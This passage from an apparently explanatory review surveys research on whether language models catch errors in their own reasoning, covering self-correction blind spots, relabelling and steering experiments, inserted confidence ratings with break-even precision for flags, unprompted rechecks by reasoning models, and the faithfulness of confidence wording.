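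The full test has 286 trivial questions like this one, 1,313 GSM8K solutions in which GPT-4.1 planted a mistake, and 448 solutions from PRM800K with errors that a language model really made. Tsui counted how often each model still reached the right answer, and defined the "self-correction blind spot" as

$$1 - \frac{P(\text{right answer} \mid \text{error in the model's text})}{P(\text{right answer} \mid \text{error in the user's text})}$$

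A model's blind spot is the relative drop in its recovery rate when errors appear in its own text instead of the user's. For example, a model that recovers from 80% of errors in the user's text and 20% of the same errors in its own has a blind spot of 1 − 20/80 = 75%, although it fails on 80% of the errors in its own text. The measure is set at 0 for a model that never recovers from the user's errors.

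Across 14 open models without reasoning training, the blind spot averaged 64.5%. The table gives the models' average share of right answers.

| Where the error appears | Trivial questions | GSM8K | PRM800K |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's message | 91% | 88% | 62% |
| Model's own reply | 50% | 18% | 20% |
| Model's own reply, followed by "Wait" | 96% | 80% | 50% |

These questions are too easy for lack of ability to explain the gap. Claude Sonnet 4 answered nearly all the trivial questions correctly when the error was in the user's message, but only 43% when it was in its own reply. The models also differed far more than their abilities would suggest. Llama 4 Scout corrected 98% of the trivial errors in its own reply, while Qwen3-14B, with its reasoning mode off, corrected 0.4%.

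But the two conditions differ in more than the apparent author. After an error in the user's message, the model starts a new reply and can solve the problem from scratch, but when the error is in its own reply, it has already given an answer and would usually stop there. Tsui acknowledges that the design can't separate the label from the position in the conversation and limits the claims to "conversational role" rather than authorship.

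### Errors that the model really made

Planted errors may be easier to correct than natural ones, so Tsui also collected mistakes that three small models had made and left uncorrected. Tsui then showed each model its own mistakes as if a user had written them. The models reached the right answer in only 4.3% to 10.8% of cases, depending on the model and the source of the problems. The blind-spot formula is uninformative here because the success rate in the model's own text is zero by definition.

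The next table compares planted errors in GSM8K solutions with natural errors in solutions to the easier ProcessBench problems, which come from GSM8K and MATH. The comparison depends on the assumption that a model would repair an error in the user's text if it repaired the same error in its own.

| Model and type of error | Repaired in its own text | Repaired only in the user's text | Repaired in neither |
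|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, planted | 1.9% | 63.3% | 34.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, natural | 0% | 12.4% | 87.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, planted | 19.0% | 70.5% | 10.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, natural | 0% | 12.5% | 87.5% |

Whether the models correct a planted error depends mostly on where the text appears. For natural errors, the location matters in about one case in eight, and the models fail on the rest wherever the text appears. There are only 105 natural errors for Llama and 64 for Qwen, but the contrast is far too large to be chance. Tsui treats the repaired share as a lower bound on the errors that the models knew enough to catch, but some of these repairs may be lucky second attempts. Asking the same questions again without showing the error would show how many.

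### Whether the training data is to blame

Ordinary chat models learn mostly from polished answers. Tsui counted words that often introduce a correction, such as "Wait", "However" and "Hmm", in training sets. The median example had none in five sets used for ordinary chat models, but 30 in one large collection of text by reasoning models and 170 in another.

If models rarely correct themselves because they have seen few examples of self-correction, supplying the first word of a correction might be enough to prompt one. Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the average blind spot by 89.3% without any training. "But" and "However" also worked, though less well. The models could evidently fix many of these errors once prompted to recheck their work, and a low confidence rating written into the text can have a similar effect.

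Adding "Wait" to every answer could make a model abandon correct solutions. The experiment can't measure how often this would happen because all three datasets contain only wrong solutions.

Tsui also trained Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 examples of reasoning that included self-corrections. This cut its average blind spot by 76.0%. Over 98% of the examples came from outside mathematics, so the model is unlikely to have improved just by learning more mathematics. On GSM8K, its success rate after an error in its own reply rose from 2% to 36%.

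On GSM8K, the blind spot shrank partly because the trained model did worse on errors in the user's message, where its success fell from 65% to 56%. If that figure had stayed at 65%, the remaining blind spot would have been 44% instead of 35%. On PRM800K, success with the user's errors rose from 18% to about 30%, which made the remaining blind spot larger than it would otherwise have been. A drop in success with the user's errors therefore doesn't account for the average cut of 76.0% in the blind spot.

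The training experiment shows that examples of self-correction can remove most of the gap. It is weaker evidence that a lack of such examples created the gap, since the same examples also teach a model to keep working after it has reached an answer. Still, Tsui also found that reasoning models, whose training includes many corrections, had small blind spots or even did better with errors in their own text, which fits the explanation.

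### Changing the label

Tsui tested the label more directly by changing how a model represents it internally. Tsui first recorded two small models' activations at the end of each error, once with the error in the model's reply and once with it in the user's message. The average difference between the two gives a direction that roughly represents "this is my own text". When Tsui subtracted this direction while Llama-3.1-8B processed an error in its own reply, the model's success on GSM8K rose from 2% to 26%. Subtracting a random direction of the same size had no effect.

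This is good evidence that the label itself suppresses some corrections, but 26% is well below the 65% that Llama reached with errors in the user's message. Adding "Wait" barely moved the activations along this direction, so it must work mainly in some other way.

In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) tested larger models by changing only the text. They planted a wrong claim, such as 5 × 16 = 96, in the block where a model writes its thoughts. They kept the cases where the model continued without correcting it, then told the model to audit its reasoning and name any wrong result. In the comparison runs, they left the claim in the thoughts but added an exact copy under another label, such as a user's message, a calculator's output or a "memory" supplied by the system. A separate model judged whether the response explicitly identified the claim as wrong.

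The table shows how often it did so in six of the 12 settings. Each setting combines a model with a type of task and has 30 cases.

| Model and task | No copy | User's message | Calculator | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B, arithmetic | 0% | 60% | 3% | 87% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, logic puzzles | 0% | 93% | 27% | 77% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, arithmetic | 17% | 43% | 43% | 70% |
| GPT-4o, arithmetic | 40% | 90% | 87% | 83% |
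| Claude Sonnet 4, arithmetic | 53% | 93% | 90% | 93% |
| gpt-oss-20B, arithmetic | 77% | 93% | 80% | 93% |

In 10 of the 12 settings, at least one label brought a statistically significant gain, and the best label added between 23 and 93 points. Nine of these settings still had a significant gain after correcting for multiple comparisons. In the two settings where no label brought a significant gain, the models already identified at least two-thirds of the errors, which left less room to improve.

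To test whether repetition alone drew attention to the claim, Chen and colleagues also put the second copy inside the thoughts. For Qwen2.5-72B on arithmetic, this raised the rate only from 17% to 23%, compared with 70% for the memory label. A general warning that earlier thoughts might contain errors lowered the rate to 3%.

Other controls suggest that the meaning of the label matters more than the role of the message. Putting the copy in plain brackets raised Qwen's rate to 33%, and putting it in a system message under a nonsense word instead of "memory" gave 30%. The large gain came only when the label suggested a source, such as "memory" or "retrieved".

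The scoring rule also limits the result, because a model gets no credit for correcting an error without naming it. Without a copy, Llama-3.3-70B never named the wrong arithmetic claim, yet it gave the right final answer in 70% of cases. With the memory label, it named the claim in 87% of cases but gave the right answer in only 57%. With 30 cases, that drop could be due to chance. Chen and colleagues checked Llama's and Qwen's final answers on arithmetic and found that no label significantly changed either model's accuracy.

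Relabelling therefore made models report errors more often, without making them measurably better at solving the problem. Chen and colleagues say the models had lacked "addressability", the ability to treat an earlier claim as a separate thing to reject. This matters for step ratings because if a model silently works around a bad step, a controlling program can't tell which step failed. But someone has to pick out the suspect claim before relabelling it, and Chen and colleagues didn't test how often a model would reject a correct claim under a new label.

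An experiment with debating models separates the effect of a text's label from the effect of its position. In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) had copies of a model exchange answers, then swapped the labels so that another copy's response appeared as the model's own earlier one. In three open models of about 8 to 10 billion parameters, the swap multiplied the odds that the model would choose that answer over its rival by 2.1 to 3.7. Moving the response elsewhere in the prompt changed the odds by about 3% at most. However, the experiment measures which answer a model prefers rather than whether it catches errors, and many of the questions concern values or safety and have no agreed answer.

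Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) found in *Self-Attribution Bias* that models rate the same work more favourably when it appears in their own earlier turn, but that simply telling them they wrote it has little effect.

The gap doesn't appear in every task. According to *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* (2026), models were mostly about as good at detecting edits to their own chains of thought as edits to others'. But detecting an edit is a different skill from detecting a mistake, and an edit can stand out by its style alone.

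### Mistakes that the model would make again

A model can be lenient towards its own mistakes even when nothing identifies them as its own. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six small vision-language models answer questions about medical images. Each model then judged wrong answers from all six, in a fresh session and with no indication of which model had written them.

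On average, the models accepted 71% of their own wrong answers. Jin and colleagues adjusted for how readily each model accepted answers in general and how convincing each model's errors were. They found that the odds of a model accepting a wrong answer were still 2.3 to 8.5 times as high when the answer was its own. For a model that accepted half of the comparable errors from other models, this would mean accepting 70% to 90% of its own.

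Models seem to miss these errors because they make the same mistake twice. When they answered the questions again without seeing the earlier wrong answer, they gave the same or a compatible wrong answer in 79% of cases, so a fresh session can't fix this. Asking about one visual detail that distinguished the answer from a rival answer helped somewhat. It overturned 24% of the wrongly accepted answers, but also 12% of the rightly accepted ones. These figures are for whole answers about images, so they may not carry over to steps in a written solution.

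Lu and colleagues found a related pattern in 21 models tested on text problems, ranging from school mathematics to specialist science questions. Better solvers tended to accept more wrong solutions from themselves or from models in the same family, such as other sizes of Qwen3, than weaker solvers did, but slightly fewer from other families.

Lu and colleagues converted the solutions of 12 models into numerical vectors and measured how similar each pair of models was. The more a solver's solutions resembled the checker's, the more of the solver's wrong solutions the checker accepted, both within and across model families. Across families, checking also helped less as similarity rose.

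Lu and colleagues interpret this as a bias towards familiar reasoning. But two models that make the same mistake also write similar solutions, so shared errors could produce the correlation even if neither model favours its own style. A strong solver's remaining errors are also likely to be the ones it is worst at detecting. Training for reasoning strengthened the pattern in the Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 families. After this training, the models solved more problems and became more useful as checkers for other families, but they accepted more of their own wrong solutions.

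### How all the explanations could be partly true

To correct 60 − 48 = 22, a model has to look at the line again, redo the subtraction and get 12, and then say that the 22 was wrong. It can fail at any of these steps. "Wait" makes the model more likely to look again. If the model has a blind spot, it redoes the subtraction and gets 22 again. Relabelling mainly affects whether the model says anything about the old line.

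The explanations also overlap. Training data could explain why labels matter, because chat models get far more practice responding to other people's messages than criticising their own text. Tsui and Chen et al. both suggest a cause of this kind. A blind spot is also a lack of ability on a particular problem, and a model from another family may not share it.

Nearly constant ratings like those in Theron's experiment could have any of these causes. Because his models wrote the ratings inside their own replies, both the label and the habit of carrying on may have kept the ratings high. Having the model rate the steps afterward, presented as someone else's work, would remove those two influences. But a model that would make the same mistake again would probably still rate the wrong step highly, and the small models' results on natural errors suggest this is common.

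## What happens when a model is made to doubt a step?

In Theron's experiment, the models almost never lowered their confidence when they made a mistake. A low rating is only useful if it changes what the model does next, so Theron also tested what happens when a program writes the low rating for the model.

### Changing the rating after a mistake

Theron took chains with a known first error, cut each one off right after the wrong step and inserted new confidence ratings. The model then continued as if it had written the ratings itself. In the pens example, it would continue from its own working up to 60 − 48 = 22, followed by a step confidence of 10% and a cumulative confidence of 10%, with no explanation of the mistake.

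The inserted ratings were 95%, 50% or 10%. For comparison, some chains kept the model's own ratings, and others also added the sentence "Wait, I think Step 3 contains an error", with the right step number. Theron ran all of this with both the original prompt and a version that added a rule that the model should re-examine earlier steps and fix any error if its cumulative confidence was below 50%.

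The models wrote 27,568 continuations, 21,200 of them from wrong steps and the rest from correct ones. The table shows how often a continuation from a wrong step reached the right answer.

| After the wrong step | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Phi-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own ratings | 21.4% | 13.4% | 6.6% | 3.0% |
| 95% | 21.2% | 10.6% | 4.7% | 2.0% |
| 50% | 25.9% | 16.1% | 7.8% | 23.0% |
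| 10% | 27.5% | 20.8% | 8.4% | 24.5% |
| "Wait" sentence | 37.0% | 35.2% | 13.3% | 43.0% |
| 10%, with the rule | 38.0% | 32.5% | 9.4% | 38.5% |
| "Wait" sentence, with the rule | 39.1% | 33.6% | 14.2% | 42.5% |

Without the rule, a rating of 10% led to more right answers than a rating of 95% in all four models, by 3.7 points (Mistral) to 22.5 points (Phi-4). The two ratings had the same format, so the difference came from the number, not the interruption. Phi-4's figures are the least certain because they rest on 25 chains, compared with 80 for each of the other models.

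Most of the models reacted to 50% much as they did to 10%, and only Llama clearly did better with 10%. The rule applied only below 50%, but Qwen reconsidered its work about as often at exactly 50% as at 10%.

The "Wait" sentence worked much better than a 10% rating when the prompt had no rule for how to respond to the rating. Adding the rule shrank the gap to between 1.1 and 4.0 points for Qwen, Llama and Phi-4, so a number with a rule can work nearly as well as a sentence that names the faulty step.

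No version repaired more than 43% of the wrong chains. Theron searched the continuations for words such as "wait", "mistake" and "recalculate". In a manually checked sample, 94% of the matches were genuine attempts to reconsider. With the rule and a 10% rating, Llama reconsidered in 92% of its continuations but reached the right answer in only 32.5%.

These gains may not carry over to reasoning models, which already recheck their work. Von Recum and colleagues planted disturbances in the chains of nine open reasoning models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, then added "Wait" after them. On logic problems, adding the word improved recovery from a planted wrong step by less than one point on average. The models usually recovered without it, so there was little left to gain. It helped much more, by up to 20.5 points, when the researchers replaced a step with the opening of an unrelated chain.

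### The cost of doubting a correct step

A program that inserts doubt will sometimes do so after a correct step. To measure the effect, Theron cut error-free chains at similar points and added ratings of 95% or 10%. The first four rows of the table show how often the model still reached the right answer. The last two rows show how often it reconsidered its work when it had both the rule and a 10% rating.

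| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Phi-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer, 95% | 92.6% | 81.8% | 69.7% | 93.8% |
| Right answer, 10% | 89.1% | 68.8% | 62.1% | 75.7% |
| Right answer, 95% with the rule | 89.8% | 76.2% | 69.3% | 90.3% |
| Right answer, 10% with the rule | 84.0% | 53.4% | 58.3% | 81.2% |
| Reconsidered after a wrong step | 46.7% | 92.3% | 29.5% | 83.5% |
| Reconsidered after a correct step | 42.0% | 91.7% | 23.7% | 83.5% |

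The largest loss was Llama's 22.8 points with the rule. Phi-4 lost 9 points with the rule, but that was on 18 chains and could be due to chance.

The last two rows suggest why doubt hurts performance. The models reconsidered correct steps nearly as often as wrong ones, so they were mostly responding to the number. A model that redid 60 − 48 = 12 correctly could carry on unharmed, but the lower solve rates show that these models often replaced correct work with something worse.

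One possible reason is that models give too much weight to disagreement. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, asked models to choose between two possible latitudes for a city. They then told the model what another model had supposedly answered and how accurate that model was. Suppose a model is 80% sure of its answer, and an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees. By Bayes' rule, its confidence should fall to

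$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.3}{0.8 \times 0.3 + 0.2 \times 0.7} \approx 63\%$$

so it should keep its answer. Gemma 3, GPT-4o and o1-preview gave opposing advice much more weight than supporting advice, which Bayes' rule doesn't justify. This was a test of whole answers about facts, so it offers only a possible explanation for what happened to Theron's reasoning steps.

Newer models also introduce errors into correct work when they review it. Stav and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 criticise and revise its answers to hard multiple-choice reasoning problems from a set called BBEH. The review changed 12.75% of all answers from wrong to right and 13.25% from right to wrong. *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) reports that some methods with high rates of self-correction had lower final accuracy than methods that corrected less.

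### How often a flag has to be right

Suppose a program flags suspect steps and inserts a 10% rating after each one. Let *g* be the gain when the flagged step is wrong, *c* the cost when it is correct, and π the *precision* of the flags, meaning the share that mark real errors. The average change in accuracy per flag is

$$\pi g - (1 - \pi)c$$

This is positive when

$$\pi > \frac{c}{g + c}$$

For Qwen without the rule, the gain is 27.5 − 21.2 = 6.3 points and the loss is 92.6 − 89.1 = 3.5 points. The *break-even precision* is 3.5 / (6.3 + 3.5), or about 36%, so flags can help even if nearly two in three are false alarms. For Llama, the gain is 10.2 points and the loss is 13.0, so the break-even precision is 13.0 / (10.2 + 13.0), or 56%.

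| Model | Gain and cost, no rule | Break-even | Gain and cost, with the rule | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.3 and 3.5 | 36% | 15.0 and 5.8 | 28% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.2 and 13.0 | 56% | 15.9 and 22.8 | 59% |
| Mistral-7B | 3.7 and 7.6 | 67% | 2.5 and 11.0 | 81% |
| Phi-4 | 22.5 and 18.1 | 45% | 35.0 and 9.1 | 21% |

The rule makes flags more useful for Qwen and Phi-4, but it makes the requirement stricter for Llama and Mistral.

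These thresholds are somewhat optimistic for Llama because they compare a 10% rating with an inserted 95%, when the practical alternative is to leave the model's own rating alone. Llama did better with its own ratings than with 95%, so the gain from switching to a 10% rating, without the rule, is 7.4 points. If the loss on error-free chains stays at 13.0 points, the break-even precision rises to 64%. Theron didn't test the models' own ratings on error-free chains, so the true loss could differ. He also didn't try the "Wait" sentence after correct steps, so there is no break-even figure for the version that repaired the most errors.

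### Why the models' own ratings can't supply the flags

Sharp falls in the model's own confidence are the obvious source of flags, but they are too imprecise for Llama and Qwen. Llama's confidence fell by 10 points or more as often in error-free chains as at first errors, so at most about half of these flags would be right, below its threshold of 56%. Qwen had 6 such falls at first errors and 19 in error-free chains, so at most 24% of its flags would be right, below its threshold of 36%. Mistral had only four such falls in all, and Phi-4 had none.

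Even with no false alarms, flagging the steps where Llama's confidence fell sharply would repair fewer than one in 100 of the flawed chains. Its confidence fell sharply at only 8.7% of its first errors, and making a model doubt a step repaired about 10% more of the wrong chains.

A model's confidence ratings may not reflect doubts it has written down. *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) compares confidence just before and just after a model hesitates in its reasoning. For Qwen3-VL, which works with images as well as text, confidence barely changed in 78.5% of cases and did not generally tend to fall. In one chain of reasoning, the model hesitated six times and reached a wrong answer, but rated its confidence at 9 out of 10.

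### Why precision depends on how rare errors are

A flagging system doesn't have one fixed precision. If a share *e* of steps are wrong, and the system flags a share *s* of the wrong steps and a share *f* of the correct ones, then

$$\pi = \frac{e\,s}{e\,s + (1-e)\,f}$$

The table assumes a verifier as accurate as the judge in the earlier example of 10,000 steps, which caught 85% of wrong steps and flagged 3% of correct ones. It shows the verifier's precision at different error rates and the average change in accuracy per flag, calculated from the gains and losses measured without the rule.

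| Share of steps that are wrong | Precision | Change for Qwen | Change for Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 88% | +5.1 points | +7.3 points |
| 5% | 60% | +2.4 points | +0.9 points |
| 2% | 37% | +0.1 points | −4.5 points |
| 1% | 22% | −1.3 points | −7.8 points |

The same verifier helps Llama when one step in five is wrong and harms it when one in 50 is. Correct steps are usually in the majority, and *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) points out that this can be true even in solutions that end in a wrong answer. Flags may therefore become less precise as the solving model improves, unless the verifier improves too. (The table assumes that gains and costs stay the same on easier problems, which nobody has tested for these models.)

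In practice, many of the steps that models flag as unsound are sound. *LUCID* (2026) describes a model that judges reasoning steps and uses feedback to correct its judgments. On 1,000 steps, the feedback cut false alarms from 144 to 76. But the model's F1 score for detecting unsound steps was still only about 0.2 out of 1, which implies that fewer than one in five of the remaining flags were right.

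The chance of a false alarm also grows with each correct step before the model's first mistake. Theron gives the example of a verifier that flags 5% of correct steps. If the first error is at step 6, the chance of reaching it without a false alarm is 0.95⁵, or 77%. Theron counts the other 23% as lost accuracy, which is too pessimistic because most correct chains still reach the right answer after a false alarm. If a false alarm lowers accuracy by 13 points, as it does for Llama, the average loss would be about 3 points.

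### When accurate warnings still do harm

Even a system that predicts failure well can make results worse. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to predict from an agent's steps whether the whole run would fail, which it did with an AUROC of 0.94. When the model predicted failure, a program either undid the agent's last action or added a warning.

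On HotPotQA, where the agents already succeeded more than half the time, none of the versions improved the success rate. With the best version for each agent, GLM-4.7's success rate was unchanged, Qwen3-8B's fell by 2.3 points and MiniMax-M2.1's fell by 25.5. Nearly all the harm came from interruptions in the first two steps of runs that would have succeeded. After one interruption, an agent often dropped a correct answer and started an unnecessary search, which triggered further interruptions.

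Vasudev and colleagues derive a break-even rule of the same form as Theron's, but for whole runs. If interruptions rescue a share *r* of failing runs and ruin a share *d* of successful ones, they help only when the agent's normal failure rate is above *d*/(*r* + *d*). In a trial on ALFWorld's household tasks with Qwen3-8B, *r* was 12% and *d* was 56%, so the threshold was 82%. The agent normally failed 89% of the time, so by this rule interruptions should help slightly. In the full test, adding warnings raised the success rate by 2.8 points.

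The researchers also estimated how much a perfect predictor of failure could gain on HotPotQA by counting only interruptions of runs that would have failed. The gain was 4 to 8 points, while running the agent twice and always choosing the better result would have gained 7 to 11. The second estimate also assumes perfect judgment, but it suggests that choosing between finished attempts can be safer than interrupting one.

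### Telling the model which step is weak

The interventions so far mostly tell a model that something may be wrong, but more specific feedback can help it keep the correct part of its work. In an example from *Process Supervision via Verbal Critique Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-5.4 Nano used the right method on a competition problem but counted one case twice in step 5. When told that its answer was wrong and that it should recheck its cases and try another way of counting, it abandoned the method and made a new mistake. It fixed step 5 and got the right answer when told that steps 1 to 4 were correct and that step 5 counted a case twice.

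Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Multi-step Reasoning Failures in Black-box LLMs via Stepwise Confidence Attribution*, tested this kind of feedback without a written diagnosis. They sampled 20 solutions to each problem, kept those with the right answer, and gave a step a high score if it resembled steps in those solutions, rather than using the model's rating of its own steps. A second version trains a small network to predict which steps resemble those in correct solutions, so it can score new solutions without an answer key.

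Three models then made a second attempt at questions they had answered incorrectly from MoreHopQA, a dataset whose questions require several linked facts. The models were Llama-3.1-8B, Phi-4-reasoning and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. In one form of feedback, the model was told only that its answer was wrong, while in the other it was also shown its earlier reasoning and the steps with low scores. The second form improved the rate of successful correction by up to 13.5%, with the largest gains in the two reasoning models.

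Some of this gain may not come from locating the error, because only the longer feedback included an instruction to reanalyse the problem and give a different answer. Every first answer was wrong, so the test also couldn't measure how often the feedback would lead the model to change a correct answer to a wrong one.

The trained network's scores were better at identifying wrong steps than the models' own judgments were. Across the three models and three datasets, the scores had an AUROC of 0.58 to 0.81, compared with 0.40 to 0.53 for the option probability that a step was "true". Among the lowest-scoring fifth of steps, 78% to 85% were wrong. That precision would exceed most of Theron's break-even thresholds, but errors were very common in these solutions. Even among the other four-fifths of steps, 17% to 55% were wrong, so flags based on the same scores would be less precise for a model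 that rarely makes mistakes.

The method also depends on having correct solutions to compare against. Liu and colleagues replaced the answer key with a majority vote among the sampled solutions. On MoreHopQA, AUROC barely changed for Phi-4-reasoning, whose majority answers were usually right, but fell from 0.65 to 0.57 for Llama, whose majority answers were often wrong.

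## Does the rechecking that reasoning models do unprompted catch errors?

In Theron's experiment, a program had to write "Wait" into the chain, but reasoning models often write it themselves. Without being prompted to check their work, they write "let me check" or "hold on", go back over an earlier step and then continue.

A model asked to rate its reasoning steps gives each one a number. When it rechecks unprompted, it chooses which steps to revisit and usually redoes some of the work, which can repair an error directly. But these rechecks don't come with probabilities, so nobody can calculate a calibration error from them.

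Here are three invented rechecks of the subtraction in the pens problem:

- A useful one: "60 − 48 = 22. Wait, 48 + 22 is 70, not 60. So 12 are left."
- An empty one: "60 − 48 = 12. Let me double-check. 60 − 48 is 12, yes."
- A failed one: "60 − 48 = 22. Let me double-check. 60 − 48 is 22, yes."

Real chains contain similar passages. In an example from *ReasoningFlow* (Lee, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), a model calculated the mass of a chemical group as 16 + 13 = 31, went back, corrected it to 16 + 29 = 45 and used the new figure in its answer. In an example from *Self-Verification Dilemma* (Long, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a model reached a count of 770, remarked that it seemed a bit high and redid the whole calculation. It wrote "Correct" after several lines and got 770 again.

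### How often a recheck changes anything

Long and colleagues had GPT-5 label each step in competition mathematics solutions written by four open reasoning models of 7 to 32 billion parameters. Steps in which the model commented on its own reasoning often made up a third or more of the chain, and were most common on MATH500, the easiest set. Long and colleagues divided these steps into *rechecks*, which test a result already written, and *rethinks*, which change the approach. For Qwen3-8B, 40% to 58% of these steps were rechecks, and about 85% to 95% of the rechecks corrected nothing.

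A human expert independently labelled 1,000 of these steps and agreed with GPT-5 on 88.7% of them. By the expert's labels, 54 of 482 rechecks (11%) corrected an error.

The other 89% didn't necessarily fail. If 5% of steps are wrong and a model rechecks steps at random, even a perfect checker will confirm 95% of them. The labelling instructions also put rechecks that miss a real error in the same category as those that confirm a correct result, so the empty and failed examples above would count alike. The figures show how often rechecks correct something, but not what share of errors they catch.

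Suppressing the rechecks gives a better idea of their value. A small classifier detected when a model was about to recheck, and a program then inserted a sentence saying that the result needed no further checking. In a selective version, the program looked up the 30 most similar rechecks in a collection of 10,000 and inserted the sentence only if more than 80% of them had been unnecessary. The table shows averages over five sets of problems.

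| | Qwen3-8B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | QwQ-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers, no suppression | 81.0% | 66.7% | 82.9% |
| Right answers, all detected rechecks suppressed | 79.6% | 64.2% | 81.2% |
| Right answers, selective suppression | 81.4% | 65.8% | 83.5% |
| Text saved, all / selective | 11% / 9% | 11% / 8% | 13% / 9% |

Suppressing every detected recheck lowered accuracy in 14 of the 15 combinations of model and problem set, so some rechecks catch errors that affect the final answer. The average loss was only 1.4 to 2.5 points, but the models sometimes started checking again after the interruption, so removing every recheck might lower accuracy further. Suppressing only selected rechecks changed accuracy by less than a point either way.

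### When the model does correct a step

Lee and colleagues report more favourable results. They analysed chains from three reasoning models (QwQ-32B, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b) and two ordinary models. The models checked a recent step about 19 times per chain and the final answer about 6 times.

When a model explicitly corrected a statement, the judge, Gemini 3 Flash, labeled 64% of the originals and 84% of the replacements as right. The corrections therefore reduced errors overall, but most of the originals had already been labeled right. The judge may have missed errors in some of those.

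The two studies are compatible, because Long and colleagues counted all rechecks, while this comparison covers only those that ended in an explicit correction. If one in nine of the 19 local checks in a typical chain led to a correction, the chain would contain about two corrections.

Reasoning models also crudely rate their own steps without being asked, through remarks such as "that seems straightforward" or "I'm not sure". On mathematics and science questions, 78% of the steps with positive remarks were right, compared with 66% for uncertain remarks and 46% for negative ones. If a program flagged every step with a negative remark as wrong, 54% of its flags would be right. That is above the break-even precision for Qwen in Theron's experiment (36%) and just below Llama's (56%), although the remarks came from different models.

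Many uncaught errors do no harm. Only 14% of the wrong steps in the reasoning models' chains contributed to a wrong final answer, and 80% had no connection to the final answer, often because the model had abandoned that line of work. These shares depend on links between steps drawn by another model, Gemini 3 Pro. Its links had an F1 score of 0.65 against hand-drawn ones, and a missing link can make a harmful error look unconnected to the final answer.

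### Errors that the text never mentions

Models can leave errors in their work that they are able to fix once an outside check points them out. Elimelech, Shalyt and Kaminer (2026), in *Catch It Where It Happens*, ran a computer algebra program alongside three open models as they solved 2,700 symbolic mathematics problems. When an equation failed a numerical test, the program flagged the mismatch and let the model continue, without supplying a correction. It flagged 53% of Qwen3-30B's answers. Accuracy on flagged answers rose by 10 points for that model and by about 6 points for Qwen3-4B and Gemma-4-12B. Both Qwen models were the ordinary versions, and reasoning models might have caught more of these errors unaided.

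A reasoning model can also recover from an error without mentioning it. Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, planted arithmetic mistakes such as 3 + 4 = 6 in the reasoning of four open models. Three smaller models trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs explicitly corrected the mistake in fewer than 6% of GSM8K problems. In 55% to 78% of the problems, their reasoning ended with a wrong result, but they then gave the right final answer. Qwen3-4B explicitly corrected the mistake much more often, in 43% of GSM8K problems and 82% of MATH500 problems. *Fragile Thoughts* (2026) describes a similar case in which a newer model, Gemini 3 Flash, reached the right answer after a planted error without mentioning the error.

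Models rarely make this silent recovery when the mistake is their own. When no errors were planted and the reasoning ended with a wrong result, the final answer was right in at most 11% of cases. That figure excludes any mistakes the models fixed earlier in the chain.

Expressions of doubt may themselves help a model solve problems. When von Recum and colleagues had another model paraphrase a reasoning model's chain of thought, the paraphrase had fewer of these expressions, and the reasoning model solved fewer problems when it continued from there. But paraphrasing changes the style of the whole text, so the reduced doubt may not be the only cause.

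### Whether the wording matches internal confidence

A reader might take "maybe" as a sign that the model has low confidence in a step. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* tests this with a score for each step:

$$F = 1 - |D - C|$$

*D* is how certain the wording sounds and *C* is an estimate of the model's internal confidence, both on a scale from 0 to 1. Gemini 2.5 Flash sets *D*, guided by examples based on how people interpret phrases of certainty. The researchers estimate *C* in three ways:

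- The token measure is high when the model strongly favours a few possible next tokens.
- The running measure combines token probabilities with the model's activations, so that doubt about earlier steps carries over to later ones.
- The sampling measure cuts the chain just before the step, generates ten continuations and takes the share that agree with the original step.

The score measures whether a step's wording is faithful, not whether the step is correct. Suppose a model writes "60 − 48 is clearly 22", with a *D* of 0.95, and nine of the ten continuations also give 22. *C* is then 0.9 and the step scores 0.95, although it is wrong. If the model writes "60 − 48 might be 12", with a *D* of 0.4, and all ten continuations give 12, the step scores only 0.4, although it is right.

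The results show the same separation. The table compares AIME, a mathematics competition, with the much harder HLE questions. Its faithfulness scores average over the range of confidence each model showed.

| Model and questions | Right answers | Certainty of wording | Token confidence | Faithfulness, token measure | Faithfulness, sampling measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-8B, AIME | 63% | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.79 | 0.66 |
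| DeepSeek-R1-8B, HLE | 6% | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.65 |
| QwQ-32B, AIME | 87% | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| QwQ-32B, HLE | 11% | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.74 | 0.66 |

DeepSeek-R1-8B was right ten times as often on AIME as on HLE, but its wording was equally faithful to its confidence on both. A faithfulness score near 0.8 doesn't show that wording follows confidence from step to step, since a model that always sounds fairly sure, and usually is, would also score well. Across steps, the correlation between wording and confidence was 0.45 with the token measure, 0.21 with the running measure and 0.16 with sampling. The three measures often disagree about the same chain, and nobody knows which is most accurate.

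Training on reasoning chains can make a model's wording less certain without lowering its token confidence. Researchers compared Llama-3.1-8B with a copy trained on chains written by DeepSeek-R1. On graduate-level questions, the certainty of its wording fell from 0.80 to 0.46, while its token confidence rose slightly, from 0.74 to 0.79. The faithfulness of its wording to its confidence dropped from 0.80 to 0.60. Prompting for more faithful wording raised accuracy but left faithfulness almost unchanged.

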